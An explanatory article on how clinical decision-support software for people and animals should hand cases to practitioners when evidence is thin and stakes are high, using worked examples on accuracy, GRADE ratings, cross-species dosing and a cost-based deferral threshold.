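# Human oversight of clinical decision-support tools when evidence is thin and stakes are high

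## What clinical decision-support tools are and who decides

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a practitioner information or advice about diagnosing or treating a particular patient. The practitioner is the licensed doctor, veterinarian or other clinician responsible for that patient. *Clinical Decision Support*, the guidance page of the US federal office for health information technology (ONC), includes any digital tool that provides timely information specific to one person. Its examples include order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and drugs for a condition), patient summaries, diagnostic support and automatic reminders.

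That definition does not require artificial intelligence or specify who makes the decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes a traditional design in which software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised body of medical knowledge and presents an assessment to the clinician, who decides. The American Medical Informatics Association's 2026 *Proposed Policy Positions* repeats the federal definition and adds that people with the right knowledge and skill should make the final clinical choice. In practice, how much choice a tool leaves the practitioner depends on what it presents and when.

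### Five roles for one tool

In a hypothetical case, a five-year-old Labrador has vomited for two days, and the veterinarian has taken an X-ray of its abdomen. If a swallowed stone is blocking the intestine, the dog needs surgery soon. If its stomach is inflamed, fluids and an anti-nausea drug are usually enough, and surgery would harm the dog needlessly. Software could play any of five roles here.

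1. It shows information. The screen sets the new film beside one from last year and gives the width of the widest loop of intestine. The veterinarian does all the interpreting.
2. It raises an alert. The software marks the film as a possible obstruction and moves it to the top of the day's list. If it detects nothing, no mark appears, and the veterinarian may or may not take that as reassurance.
3. It ranks options: obstruction 60%, inflamed stomach 25%, pancreatitis 10%, something else 5%.
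4. It makes one recommendation, which is to refer the dog for surgery today. The veterinarian can still refuse, but the alternatives have gone from the screen.
5. It acts alone. The software issues a final report of "no obstruction" and releases the discharge instructions before any veterinarian has opened the image.

For a patient with abdominal pain and a CT scan, the same roles would range from displaying earlier scans to booking the operating theatre.

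The same program could underlie all five. The people who design and install the product decide whether a computed 60% chance of obstruction appears in a list, triggers an alarm, becomes an instruction or starts an action.

Medical billing has its own version of this scale. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US insurers use to pay for physicians' work, and since January 2022 the code set has defined three classes of software. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains them. Assistive software detects something a physician might otherwise miss and leaves the analysis to the physician. Augmentative software measures or analyses, for instance by estimating blood flow in a coronary artery from a CT scan, and the physician interprets the result. Autonomous software draws the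 clinical conclusion itself, as one retinal exam for people with diabetes does. The AMA's coding panel revised the definitions in May 2026 but kept the three classes (AMA, *CPT Appendix S*).

"Autonomous" covers more in that scheme than it does in ordinary speech. At the lowest of its three levels, the software only offers a diagnosis or a treatment, and nothing happens until a physician acts. At the middle level, the software starts the action and gives the physician a chance to override it. At the top level, the action goes ahead unless a physician takes the initiative to stop it. A recommendation to operate on the Labrador and a discharge that goes out with nobody watching would both count as autonomous, because the software does the interpreting in both cases. They differ in whether a physician has to act first, which is the difference that matters most for the question of who decides.

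A tool can also have more than one role. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article on automated decisions in health care, describes partly automated systems, which make the medical decision but request human input in certain instances. The dog software might issue its own report on most films but pass the case to the veterinarian, which is called deferral, when the film is blurred or shows a breed that was rare among its training images.

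### From MYCIN to agents

Programs of this kind date from the early 1970s. One of the first, AAPHelp, supported the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain, according to the short history in *The iOSC3 System*. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to advise on severe infections. It used several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, gram-negative rods in the blood culture of a patient with serious burns counted as weak evidence (0.4, where 1 is certainty) for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. The program worked backwards from a list of candidate organisms, prompted the doctor for the findings its rules needed, combined the evidence and proposed drugs.

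In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a junior specialist, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all hundred prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. The test used only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best Stanford specialist by two ratings out of eighty. The graders found no prescriber's treatment acceptable more than about two-thirds of the time, partly because they disagreed among themselves about the right treatment.

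*Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's developers, reports that the team planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. Decision-support tools in the 1970s took a lot of a doctor's time and connected poorly with other hospital systems. Sutton and colleagues note that people were also already asking who would be at fault when a doctor used a recommendation that the program could not fully explain.

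Decision support entered ordinary practice through prescribing software that checks each order for a wrong dose, a duplicate drug or a dangerous combination. Sutton and colleagues count these warnings among the most widespread forms of decision support, and they cite an estimate that up to 65% of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination. They also found no standard for which warnings a system should show. Many of the warnings are irrelevant, so doctors start to dismiss them, including the important ones.

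In much of the world, a program now also writes the report on an electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and a cardiologist checks and approves it. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN for his dissertation, compared the newer image classifiers to that arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2019). These classifiers learn from labelled pictures, without hand-written rules, to sort new ones, such as skin lesions into malignant and benign. Their scores are hard to translate into reasons. Shortliffe thought that tolerable where the doctor can validate the result by looking at the same picture, but unacceptable in a tool that advises a doctor directly on diagnosis or treatment. The test is whether the person who approves the output can check it independently.

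Most AI medical products authorised in the United States now read images. When Frank and colleagues wrote in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 343 AI products. By early December 2025 it had authorised 1,357, more than three in four of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The researchers behind that count could link only 34 of the products, or 2.5%, to a registered prospective trial, which sets out its plan first and then follows patients forward. A hospital that buys one of the others knows that the FDA authorised it, but seldom has a trial showing whether patients fare better.

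Language models, which learn from text and can answer free-form questions about a patient, have widened the range of advice that tools can give. Agents are widening it further. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, July 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It retrieves the guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring programme. In the paper's account, agents do preparatory work and a clinician must approve any high-impact step. The paper is an opinion piece about how such systems should work and does not measure how clinics use them. Still, it shows that a single product can hold several roles within one case. An agent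 working on the Labrador's case would act alone when it fetched last year's blood results but only recommend when it came to surgery, and its choice of what to fetch would shape the recommendation.

Veterinarians can buy products that analyze radiographs and microscope slides, but many of these use proprietary algorithms that the buyer cannot inspect. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making* (Heinlein, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 3,968 veterinary professionals, of whom 39.2% used AI in medical practice and 69.5% used it for professional or administrative tasks. Their most common concern was reliability and accuracy, at 70.3%.

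### How often a tool is right

Accuracy takes more than one number to describe. Suppose the dog software works as an alarm, and two clinics each run it on 1,000 vomiting dogs. In this example, which uses invented counts, 200 of the dogs have an obstruction at the referral hospital, where other veterinarians send their hard cases, and only 20 do at the general practice.

| | Referral hospital | General practice |
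|---|---|---|
| Obstructed, flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Obstructed, not flagged (false negatives) | 20 | 2 |
| Not obstructed, flagged (false positives) | 160 | 196 |
| Not obstructed, not flagged | 640 | 784 |

Sensitivity is the share of obstructed dogs that the tool flags, here 180 of 200 (90%). Specificity is the share of unobstructed dogs that it does not flag, here 640 of 800 (80%). Both figures are the same at the general practice (18 of 20 and 784 of 980), so by these measures the tool performs equally well in both places.

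The veterinarian looking at a flag needs a different figure, though. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged dogs that really have an obstruction. At the referral hospital it is 180 of 340, or 53%. At the general practice it is 18 of 214, or 8%, and eleven flags in twelve are false alarms. The tool has not got worse. There are simply far more healthy intestines for it to be wrong about. In general

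positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. As the prevalence shrinks, the second term in the bracket swamps the first.

Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged dogs that are free of obstruction, by contrast rises from 97% at the hospital to 99.7% at the practice. There are twenty false negatives (obstructed dogs that were not flagged) at the hospital and two at the practice.

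Heinlein recounts a test in which Pomerantz and colleagues ran a commercial product, Vetology AI, on chest radiographs. It flagged 31 of 56 cases with confirmed lung masses and correctly passed 30 of 32 normal ones, for a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 94%. Of the 33 cases it flagged, 31 had a mass, but so did 25 of the 55 (45%) it did not flag. These counts hardly support Heinlein's conclusion that the software is better at ruling disease out than at verifying it.

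In the study, 56 of the 88 animals had masses, a higher share than any ordinary clinic sees. If 50 in 1,000 had one, the same rates would produce about 28 correct flags and 59 false ones, so about a third of flags would be right. The 913 unflagged films would include about 22 with masses, so the absence of a flag would lower the risk of a mass only from 5% to 2.4%. The specificity was estimated from only 32 normal cases, and one more false alarm among them would have raised the expected false flags from 59 to 89.

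Many tools also attach a probability to each answer. A tool is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 100 films that it scores at 70% for obstruction, about 70 should show one. A well-calibrated tool is not necessarily useful. Software that gave every dog at the referral hospital a 20% chance of obstruction would be perfectly calibrated there, but it would not separate sick dogs from well ones. A tool that is well calibrated at one site also may not be at another. If the alarm in the table printed "53%" under each flag, that figure would be correct at the hospital but more than six times the true rate at the general practice.

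This matters for deferral, because a tool that hands its doubtful cases to a veterinarian must be able to identify them. Whether it should hand over a case depends on how thin the evidence is about the treatment, the tool or the patient, and on how much harm a mistake would do. Handing it over helps only if the veterinarian then decides better than the software would have, but people tend to go along with a machine's advice, or its silence, even when their own judgement would have been better. A further question is who must explain the decision, and perhaps pay compensation, if the Labrador goes home with a stone in its gut and dies. It could be the veterinarian, the clinic or the company that sold the software.

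## What makes evidence thin

The evidence can be thin in three places, both for a pet tortoise with suspected pneumonia and for an 84-year-old woman on dialysis who has fallen and hurt her hip.

Evidence may be thin because researchers know too little about the treatment. Few have studied antibiotics in tortoises, so the dose in a handbook may come from another species. Dialysis changes how the body clears many painkillers, but drug trials usually leave out patients on dialysis.

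Evidence can be thin because nobody has checked how well a tool works on patients like the one being treated. Software trained on chest X-rays of dogs may still return an answer for a tortoise, and a program that finds fractures may have been trained on people half the patient's age.

Facts about the patient may also be missing. The veterinarian does not know how warm the owner keeps the tortoise, which affects how fast it clears the drug, and the doctor does not know whether the woman takes a blood thinner.

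What a practitioner can do depends on what information is missing. New dose studies will come too late for either patient. A developer or a large hospital can test the software on tortoises or very old people, but not in time for a decision this afternoon. The practitioner can often get a missing fact about the patient by phone. A tool that prints "interpret with caution" in every case doesn't help the practitioner decide whether to call.

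### Certainty about the treatment

Many guideline panels rate the evidence on a treatment with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has also adopted it. For each outcome, such as death or pain, raters assign the whole body of evidence one of four levels. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* defines "high" as a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "moderate" as a belief that it is probably close. "Low" means the true effect may be markedly different from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably is.

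Under the rules in *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies of treatments starts at low. Raters can then take off one or two levels for each of five faults:

- risk of bias, when the way researchers ran a study could have skewed its result;
- imprecision, when there were too few patients to pin the effect down;
- inconsistency, when studies disagree;
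- indirectness, when the patients or treatments studied differ from the ones in question;
- publication bias, when disappointing results have probably stayed in a drawer.

Suppose the only trial of a painkiller in rabbits enrolled 18 animals, and the people scoring their pain knew which ones had received the drug. Under GRADE, the evidence starts at high, loses one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, and ends at low. A veterinarian who wants to use the result for a guinea pig should take off at least one more level for indirectness. Another rater might have taken off two levels for imprecision because the trial had only 18 animals. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably reach different ratings, and claims only that GRADE makes the steps transparent.

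A recommendation involves a further judgement. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, describes it as strong when the benefits of a treatment clearly outweigh its drawbacks and conditional when the balance is less clear. Panels should normally make strong recommendations only on high or moderate certainty. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, set out the five exceptions that the GRADE working group accepts, each with an example:

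- The patient may die, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the flu drug oseltamivir for avian influenza on evidence from seasonal flu, because the disease kills so many and no effective alternative existed.
- Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and one clearly does less harm. For an early lymphoma linked to the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, doctors should clear the infection before they consider radiotherapy.
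- The benefit is doubtful and the harm is well established, as with azathioprine plus prednisone for a scarring disease of the lungs.
- Two treatments certainly work equally well, and one may be more dangerous, as with some newer blood thinners in women who plan to become pregnant.
- The benefit is modest and the possible harm catastrophic. Testosterone might spread cancer in men who have a prostate tumour.

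Chong and colleagues then reviewed eight Irish national guidelines. Of 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) rested on low-certainty evidence, very-low-certainty evidence or no studies. Eighteen of the 96 had no studies. The researchers could fit 55 of the other 78 to one of the exceptions, usually the life-threatening one. Most of the remaining 23 concerned local procedure, such as which organisation should run a process. No guideline named an exception, so the researchers had to infer which one applied, and half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where many situations count as life-threatening. Chong and colleagues also mention less clinical motives from earlier studies. Some panels fear that readers will ignore a conditional recommendation, and some need to satisfy a health ministry.

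Hopper, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *2024 RECOVER Guidelines*, asked whether people reviving a dog or cat should start with chest compressions or with breaths. They found no study that measured survival, but two simulator experiments showed that rescuers finish the first round of compressions sooner if they begin with compressions. Registry data gave some support for starting with breaths. A disturbed heart rhythm causes only about 8% of these arrests and respiratory failure is a common cause, so early breaths might matter more than they do in adult humans. The guideline panel still strongly recommended that a team start compressions without delay, because tissues get no oxygen without circulation and securing an airway takes too long. It advised a lone rescuer to check the airway first, which takes about 15 seconds.

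The published recommendation is labelled both "strong recommendation" and "very low quality of evidence", so a veterinarian can act on it at once and still know how little evidence supports it. If a developer copies only the word "strong" into a decision-support tool, the panel's judgement about risk will look like a research finding.

### Doses borrowed from other species

Veterinarians who treat exotic pets routinely work with evidence this thin. The British Small Animal Veterinary Association (BSAVA) publishes a formulary (a handbook of drugs and doses) for rabbits, rodents, ferrets, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. In the preface to the 11th edition, BSAVA (2023) warned that many of the doses are extrapolated from other species or come from anecdotal recommendations based on apparent success. Most of the drugs are not authorised for these animals, so British veterinarians prescribe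 them with the owner's informed consent under "the cascade", a set of rules for using medicines outside their authorisation. The 12th edition covers more drugs, but BSAVA still reports a shortage of robust drug studies and controlled trials.

Extrapolation can give very different answers depending on the method. Visser and Oster (2018), in *The Educated Guess*, describe two common ones. Suppose that the established dose of a drug in dogs is 10 mg per kilogram, so that a 20 kg dog gets 200 mg. Linear scaling keeps the 10 mg per kilogram and gives a 100 g hamster 1 mg. Allometric scaling ties the dose to metabolic rate, which rises roughly with body weight to the power of 0.75:

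hamster dose = 200 mg × (0.1 kg ÷ 20 kg)^0.75 ≈ 3.8 mg.

The results differ almost fourfold, and neither is based on observations of hamsters. Visser and Oster warn that linear scaling ignores differences in how species break drugs down, sometimes with toxic results. Allometric scaling fails for drugs processed mainly by the liver, and it does not apply to birds or reptiles.

BSAVA prints doses of this kind. It states in the introduction to monographs updated in 2025 that the decision to prescribe, "and therefore the responsibility", lies solely with the veterinary surgeon, whose clinical judgement must take precedence over the printed dose.

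Plumb's, which publishes a drug reference that American veterinarians use, describes a stricter policy for that reference in *How do I know which drugs and dosages can be used*. Its expert team publishes an extra-label dose (one outside the drug's approved label) only when substantial peer-reviewed clinical evidence supports the drug's safe use in animals, though the company gives no threshold for "substantial". Plumb's advises against using a drug in any species not listed under it.

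Either policy can mislead someone in a hurry. A dose from a trial in forty parrots looks much like a dose that happened to work for one veterinarian, which is why BSAVA adds references where it has them. A blank avoids that false precision, but it looks the same whether the drug has killed ferrets or has never been tried in one. The ferret still needs treatment, so a veterinarian who finds the blank may call a specialist, or may scale a dose from another species with less checking than BSAVA's editors would have given it. Software could improve on both policies by labelling each dose as coming from a trial in this species, a calculation from another species, or clinical anecdote.

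Language models can easily lose that label. *User Beware*, a case series from October 2026 on drug doses for people with kidney impairment, explains that the same prompt can return meaningfully different doses. The risk is greatest where the literature has no single dominant answer, as with patients whose kidneys have suddenly failed. Someone who reads only one reply can't tell from it that another might give a different dose.

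Citations are only a partial remedy. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 67 veterinary questions, requiring them to back each claim with excerpts from published articles. The model that quoted most accurately reproduced 93% of its excerpts word for word, while the least accurate made up more than 14% in whole or in part. A genuine excerpt may still not support the sentence it follows, so the paper's scoring method splits each answer into single claims, checks each one against its excerpt, and gives the most weight to claims that would do the most harm if wrong. If a sentence contains four trivial claims that the excerpt supports and a dose that it does not, a plain count would put its support at 80%, but the VetScore formula puts it at about 7%. Even a perfect score shows only that the excerpt backs the claim, so a dose could score perfectly when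 the evidence for it is anecdotal, such as one veterinarian's experience with three iguanas.

### Whether the tool works on such patients

Developers usually test a model on cases held back from its training data, so the test cases come from the same hospitals and machines as the training cases. External validation is a harder test that uses cases from an institution that contributed no training data.

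Guevara-Flores, López-Rojas and Vásquez-Coronel (2026), in *Deep learning for diagnostic and clinical decision support in companion animals*, reviewed 57 studies of diagnostic models for dogs and cats, some with reported accuracies of up to 99%. Only six studies used external validation, and only seven reported keeping all of each animal's data in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, images of the same dog can end up in both sets, and a model can score well by relying on features peculiar to that dog. Yet 55 of the 57 studies earned a high overall quality score in the review, because points for a clear description of the model made up for points lost on testing. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss that inadequate testing was the main weakness.

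Models tend to perform worse in external tests. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* compared internal and external results for six models in human medicine. All six did somewhat worse on external data, often with the largest drops in specificity. One model trained to detect fractures in younger patients had sharply lower specificity in an older group. Six models are a small sample, but the review cites a larger analysis in which most models also lost accuracy.

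The usual explanation is domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The patients may be older, the images may come from another make of scanner, or the disease may be rarer. The obstruction alarm was far less useful at the general practice than at the referral hospital only because obstruction was rarer there. Domain shift can also occur at a clinic where the tool used to work well, for instance when the clinic replaces its X-ray machine.

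Evidence is thinnest for groups with few cases in the training data. In *AI applications in veterinary digital health*, a survey from July 2026, 13 of 22 studies concerned dogs, and only one covered several or unspecified species. Models trained on dogs under 15 kg may also misdiagnose larger breeds, according to the survey. *The Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence in Companion Animal Care* attributes this problem to small datasets, from which models learn patterns tied to particular animals, breeds or recording conditions.

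A tool's average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. If a tool is right on 96% of 950 dogs and 60% of 50 cats, its overall accuracy is 94%, but a clinic that sees mostly cats will get much lower accuracy. Before buying, the clinic should ask the vendor for results by species.

### Facts missing about this patient

Unless a monograph notes otherwise, BSAVA's reptile doses are meant for animals living within the temperature range suited to their species. Outside that range, the tortoise's metabolism may run faster or slower, and the dose, and especially how often to give it, may have to change. A dosing tool that uses species and weight but not temperature will give a figure that depends on an unstated assumption about temperature, and the completed form will not show that anything is missing.

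*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has been tired for two months. The patient may seem to lack iron, but further blood tests may reveal coeliac disease, which stops the gut absorbing iron. To study such cases, the researchers gave language models several versions of the same patient's record, such as the history alone or the history with the scans. They had a model answer each version repeatedly and used the share of correct answers to measure whether that version contained enough information.

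By this measure, the same record can be enough for one model and too little for another that knows less medicine. Good calibration on average is also not enough. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time from the history alone and 80% of the time once it has the blood tests. If it reports 60% confidence in both situations, and they come up equally often, its confidence matches its accuracy on average. But the doctor gets no warning that the blood tests would double the chance of a right answer.

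Li and colleagues report that language models tend to answer even when the information is insufficient, but that training made models much better at predicting their own success. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a medical model's confidence rose with the strength of the clinical evidence and fell when key facts were missing, even without such training. Newer or nominally stronger models were not reliably better at this, so a hospital cannot infer how reliable a tool's confidence is from its diagnostic scores.

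### Thin evidence and low confidence

Evidence is thin when little is known about the treatment, the tool or the patient. A tool's confidence is a number that the software computes from its training and the current case. That number is often low when evidence is thin, but the software may have no data on how many trials exist or, for a veterinary tool, how many tortoises its developers tested it on.

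Asking a language model to grade the evidence does not reliably fill that gap. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models to place clinical claims on a four-level scale of evidence, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical method applied to the models' internal activity did better, but it relied largely on wording and did not carry over to new topics or grading systems. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems may do better. For now, a developer would be wiser to copy the grade from the guideline than to have the model supply one.

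The gap between confidence and evidence is widest for an unfamiliar species. For example, the developers of the obstruction software might have trained it on 40,000 dogs, 2,000 cats and 30 rabbits, and tested it on 12 more rabbits. A veterinarian uploads the film of a rabbit that stopped eating yesterday, and the software returns "obstruction, 96%". It has to divide 100% among the conditions on its list, which has no option for an unfamiliar species. A healthy rabbit keeps food in its stomach and has an enormous caecum, a pouch of gut where it ferments plants, so its normal abdomen could resemble a blocked dog's. Perhaps 96 in 100 dog films with this score do show an obstruction, but nobody knows the proportion for rabbits. Even a correct answer for all 12 test rabbits would be weak evidence, because software that gets one rabbit in five wrong has a 7% chance of achieving that.

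The tool should not display the 96%. It should state that its developers tested it on only 12 rabbits and that it has no valid probability for this patient. It could still display the film, measure the widest loop of gut and include a question about whether the rabbit has passed any droppings. If it suggests a painkiller, it should label any dose taken from dogs. A veterinarian working alone at night might prefer a doubtful number to none, but the 96% is an estimate of the risk in a dog, and a warning printed underneath would work only if the reader could disregard a figure they had already seen.

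*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its lowest mark to false certainty and its second-lowest to generic advice such as "consult a specialist." To earn a high mark, an answer must separate what is established from what is uncertain or missing.

In the reverse case, a 70-year-old man with a tremor has an electrocardiogram, and the software gives a 55% chance of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes. Suppose researchers have tested this software on thousands of outside patients. Large randomised trials have shown that blood thinners prevent strokes in people with the condition. The only weak point is the tracing, which the tremor has blurred. The software should prompt the doctor to repeat the recording with the man's arms supported, and separately show what the guideline recommends if the rhythm is confirmed, with the recommendation's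 grade. If the screen shows only "55%", the doctor may mistake doubt about the tracing for doubt about the treatment.

Good evidence can even lead to low confidence in a ranking. If trials have shown that two antibiotics cure an infection equally often, software that ranks treatments may put one at 51% and the other at 49%. A rule that sends every close call to the practitioner would treat this as a hard case. It would be more accurate to list both drugs as suitable and show their side effects, prices and dosing schedules, since the choice now depends on those.

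## How the stakes decide when a tool should defer

Software that rates two equally good antibiotics at 51% and 49% can suggest either one, because the wrong choice would do the patient almost no harm. If it is just as uncertain about whether to open a dog's abdomen, it should probably hand the case to a veterinarian. The two cases differ in their stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong decision would do.

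### What the stakes consist of

Severity is how bad the outcome would be. An unneeded anti-nausea drug does a dog very little harm, while an untreated blockage may kill it.

Harm is reversible if someone can undo it, which often depends on noticing it in time. If a doctor sets the dose of a blood thinner too high and a blood test is due on Friday, the doctor can probably lower the dose before the patient bleeds. The same mistake is far more dangerous if no test is booked. If a vet puts an animal down because of a mistaken decision, noticing the mistake afterward can't undo the harm.

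The number of patients matters because one software error can harm many of them. On a farm, a single answer may cover 20,000 chickens. A wrong dose in a widely sold program also reaches every clinic that looks it up until somebody spots it, whereas a veterinarian who misremembers a dose harms only some of her own patients.

When an error could cause severe, permanent or widespread harm, there is more reason to get a better opinion if one is available. But time pressure makes getting that opinion riskier, because the patient may deteriorate in the meantime.

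Regulators grade stakes more coarsely. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators work out common approaches, published a framework that grades medical software from I (lowest) to IV. The grade depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision.

| Patient's condition | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
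|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

A condition is critical when fast, accurate action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. Software informs care when it sets out options, drives care when it guides the next step, such as by flagging urgent scans, and treats or diagnoses when someone will act on its output immediately or soon. For a person with a suspected bowel obstruction, a program that lists possible diagnoses would be grade II, one that raises an alarm would be grade III, and one that issues the diagnosis would be grade IV. A program that diagnoses mild acne would also be grade II.

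These grades help a regulator decide how much proof to ask of a developer, and some legal risk classes are similar. They help little in deciding which patients a tool should hand over to a practitioner. The obstruction alarm has the same grade whether the film is sharp or blurred, and the grade does not reflect how often the software is wrong or whether the practitioner would do better.

### A threshold for deferral

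*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, published by C. K. Chow in 1970, gives a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name one. The machine rejects a character when the expected penalty for an error is greater than the penalty for rejection, which is fixed whatever happens to the character afterwards.

In a clinic, a practitioner decides the rejected case and may also get it wrong, so the comparison needs a second error rate:

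expected harm if the tool decides = tool's error probability × loss from an error

expected harm if it defers = practitioner's error probability × loss from an error + cost of deferring

The tool should defer when the first quantity is larger than the second, which rearranges to

(tool's error probability − practitioner's error probability) × loss from an error > cost of deferring.

Suppose the tool is wrong on 8% of films like this one and a radiologist on 5%. Let one unit be the cost of having the radiologist read a film. If an error would do 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 8 units if the tool decides and 6 if it defers (5 from the radiologist's errors plus 1 for the reading), so the tool should defer. If an error would do only 10 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.8 units if the tool decides and 1.5 if it defers, so the tool should keep the case. Deferring is better when an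 error would do more than about 33 units of harm, because the 3-point difference in error rates then prevents more than one unit of expected harm.

Chow's original rule would lead to a different decision in some of these cases. At a loss of 20, the tool's expected harm is 1.6. That is more than the reading's cost of 1, so the rule would send the film to the radiologist, even though the reading would prevent only 0.6 units of harm.

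Deferring changes expected harm by the difference between the clinician's and the tool's error rates, multiplied by the loss from an error, so a larger loss magnifies the effect whether deferring helps or harms. If a tired general practitioner would be wrong 10% of the time and the tool 8%, handing over the case adds 2 units of expected harm at a loss of 100, and 0.2 at a loss of 10, before counting the burden of the handover itself. High stakes alone are therefore no reason to defer, but they make it more important to know whether the tool or the clinician is better at this kind of case.

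A lower error rate is not enough either, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a missed obstruction does 100 units of harm and a needless operation does 20. Suppose also that, out of every 100 dogs, the tool misses one obstruction and sends seven healthy dogs for surgery, while the practitioner misses four obstructions and sends one healthy dog. The practitioner makes five errors and the tool makes eight, but the practitioner's errors do 420 units of harm and the tool's do 240. A developer who uses the rule should add up the expected harm from each kind of error separately.

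Thin evidence makes the calculation even harder because the tool's error rate may be unknown, but the threshold still shows how much testing is needed for given stakes. If the practitioner's error rate is 5% and the cost of deferring is 1, the tool can keep a case with a loss of 100 only if its own error rate is 6% or less. With a loss of 10, its error rate can be as high as 15%. Suppose the developer tests the tool on rabbits and it gets every one right. A tool with a 15% error rate has less than a 5% chance of getting 19 in a row right, but it takes 49 in a row to make a 6% error rate equally unlikely. A perfect score on 12 rabbits meets neither standard.

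### When waiting does harm

Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Medical Scans to AI Answers in Seconds* describes a hypothetical 68-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department at 2:17 a.m. with severe abdominal pain. Her CT scan shows a possible hole in the bowel, but the radiologist is covering three hospitals from home and will not read it until 4 a.m. Her fever climbs while the emergency doctor and the surgical resident wait.

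If the error rates are again 8% and 5%, the loss is 100, and each hour without treatment adds 2 units of expected harm, then a wait of an hour and three-quarters adds 3.5 units. This brings the total burden of deferring to 4.5 units. The radiologist's lower error rate reduces the expected loss by only 3 units, so it would be safer for the team to act on the software's reading. On these figures, deferring is better only if the radiologist can answer within an hour.

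The hospital can decide on antibiotics and surgery separately, though. Surgery is hard to reverse, but antibiotics are easy to stop, so the team can start them on the software's finding. If the antibiotics halve the harm from waiting, the delay adds 1.75 units of harm and the total for deferring falls to 2.75. That is just under 3, so the decision to operate should go to the radiologist after all.

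Software can also shorten the wait. AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device* covers a product that checks abdominal scans for seven urgent conditions, including bowel obstruction and free air (a sign of perforation), and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the scans the software does not flag, but a missed case may wait longer than it would have without the software. If the radiologist needs 15 minutes per scan and four flagged scans jump ahead of a perforation the software missed, that patient waits an extra hour.

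### Sending dangerous findings to a specialist

Some tools learn to estimate, for each case, whether a clinician would do better. Developers can also decide in advance that certain findings always go to a person.

RapidRead, a service from the veterinary diagnostics company Antech, uses AI to write reports on X-rays of dogs and cats. It automatically sends certain findings to a radiologist, at no extra charge, because Antech wants a radiologist to confirm them before a patient has surgery or other life-altering treatment, according to Wilson's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Veterinary Radiology*, an article that Antech paid for. These findings include intestinal obstruction and gastric torsion, in which the stomach fills with gas and twists, cutting off its blood supply. The AI report takes up to 10 minutes and the radiologist's review about two hours, according to Antech's *RapidRead*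 product page.

A two-hour delay can be dangerous for a dog with a twisted stomach. A veterinarian who suspects torsion can give fluids and release the gas while the radiologist reviews the images, just as a doctor can give antibiotics first and operate later.

The harder problem is that the review starts only if RapidRead itself identifies one of these findings. In the invented referral hospital from earlier, 200 of 1,000 vomiting dogs have an obstruction. The software flags 180 of them, along with 160 dogs that have no obstruction. Suppose a radiologist recognises 95% of obstructions and clears 95% of dogs without one, and the hospital operates on every dog whose final report lists an obstruction.

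| | Software alone | Radiologist checks flagged films | Radiologist reads every film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructions found | 180 | 171 | 190 |
| Obstructions missed | 20 | 29 | 10 |
| Needless operations | 160 | 8 | 40 |
| Films the radiologist reads | 0 | 340 | 1,000 |

Having a radiologist check the flagged films prevents 152 needless operations. It doesn't help the 20 dogs whose obstruction the software missed, because the radiologist never sees their films. The number of missed obstructions rises to 29, because the radiologist wrongly clears nine dogs that the software had correctly flagged. A better radiologist could reduce that number, but not below 20.

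This fits the purpose Wilson describes, which is to stop unnecessary surgery. A clinic would be mistaken to treat the same rule as a safeguard against missed emergencies.

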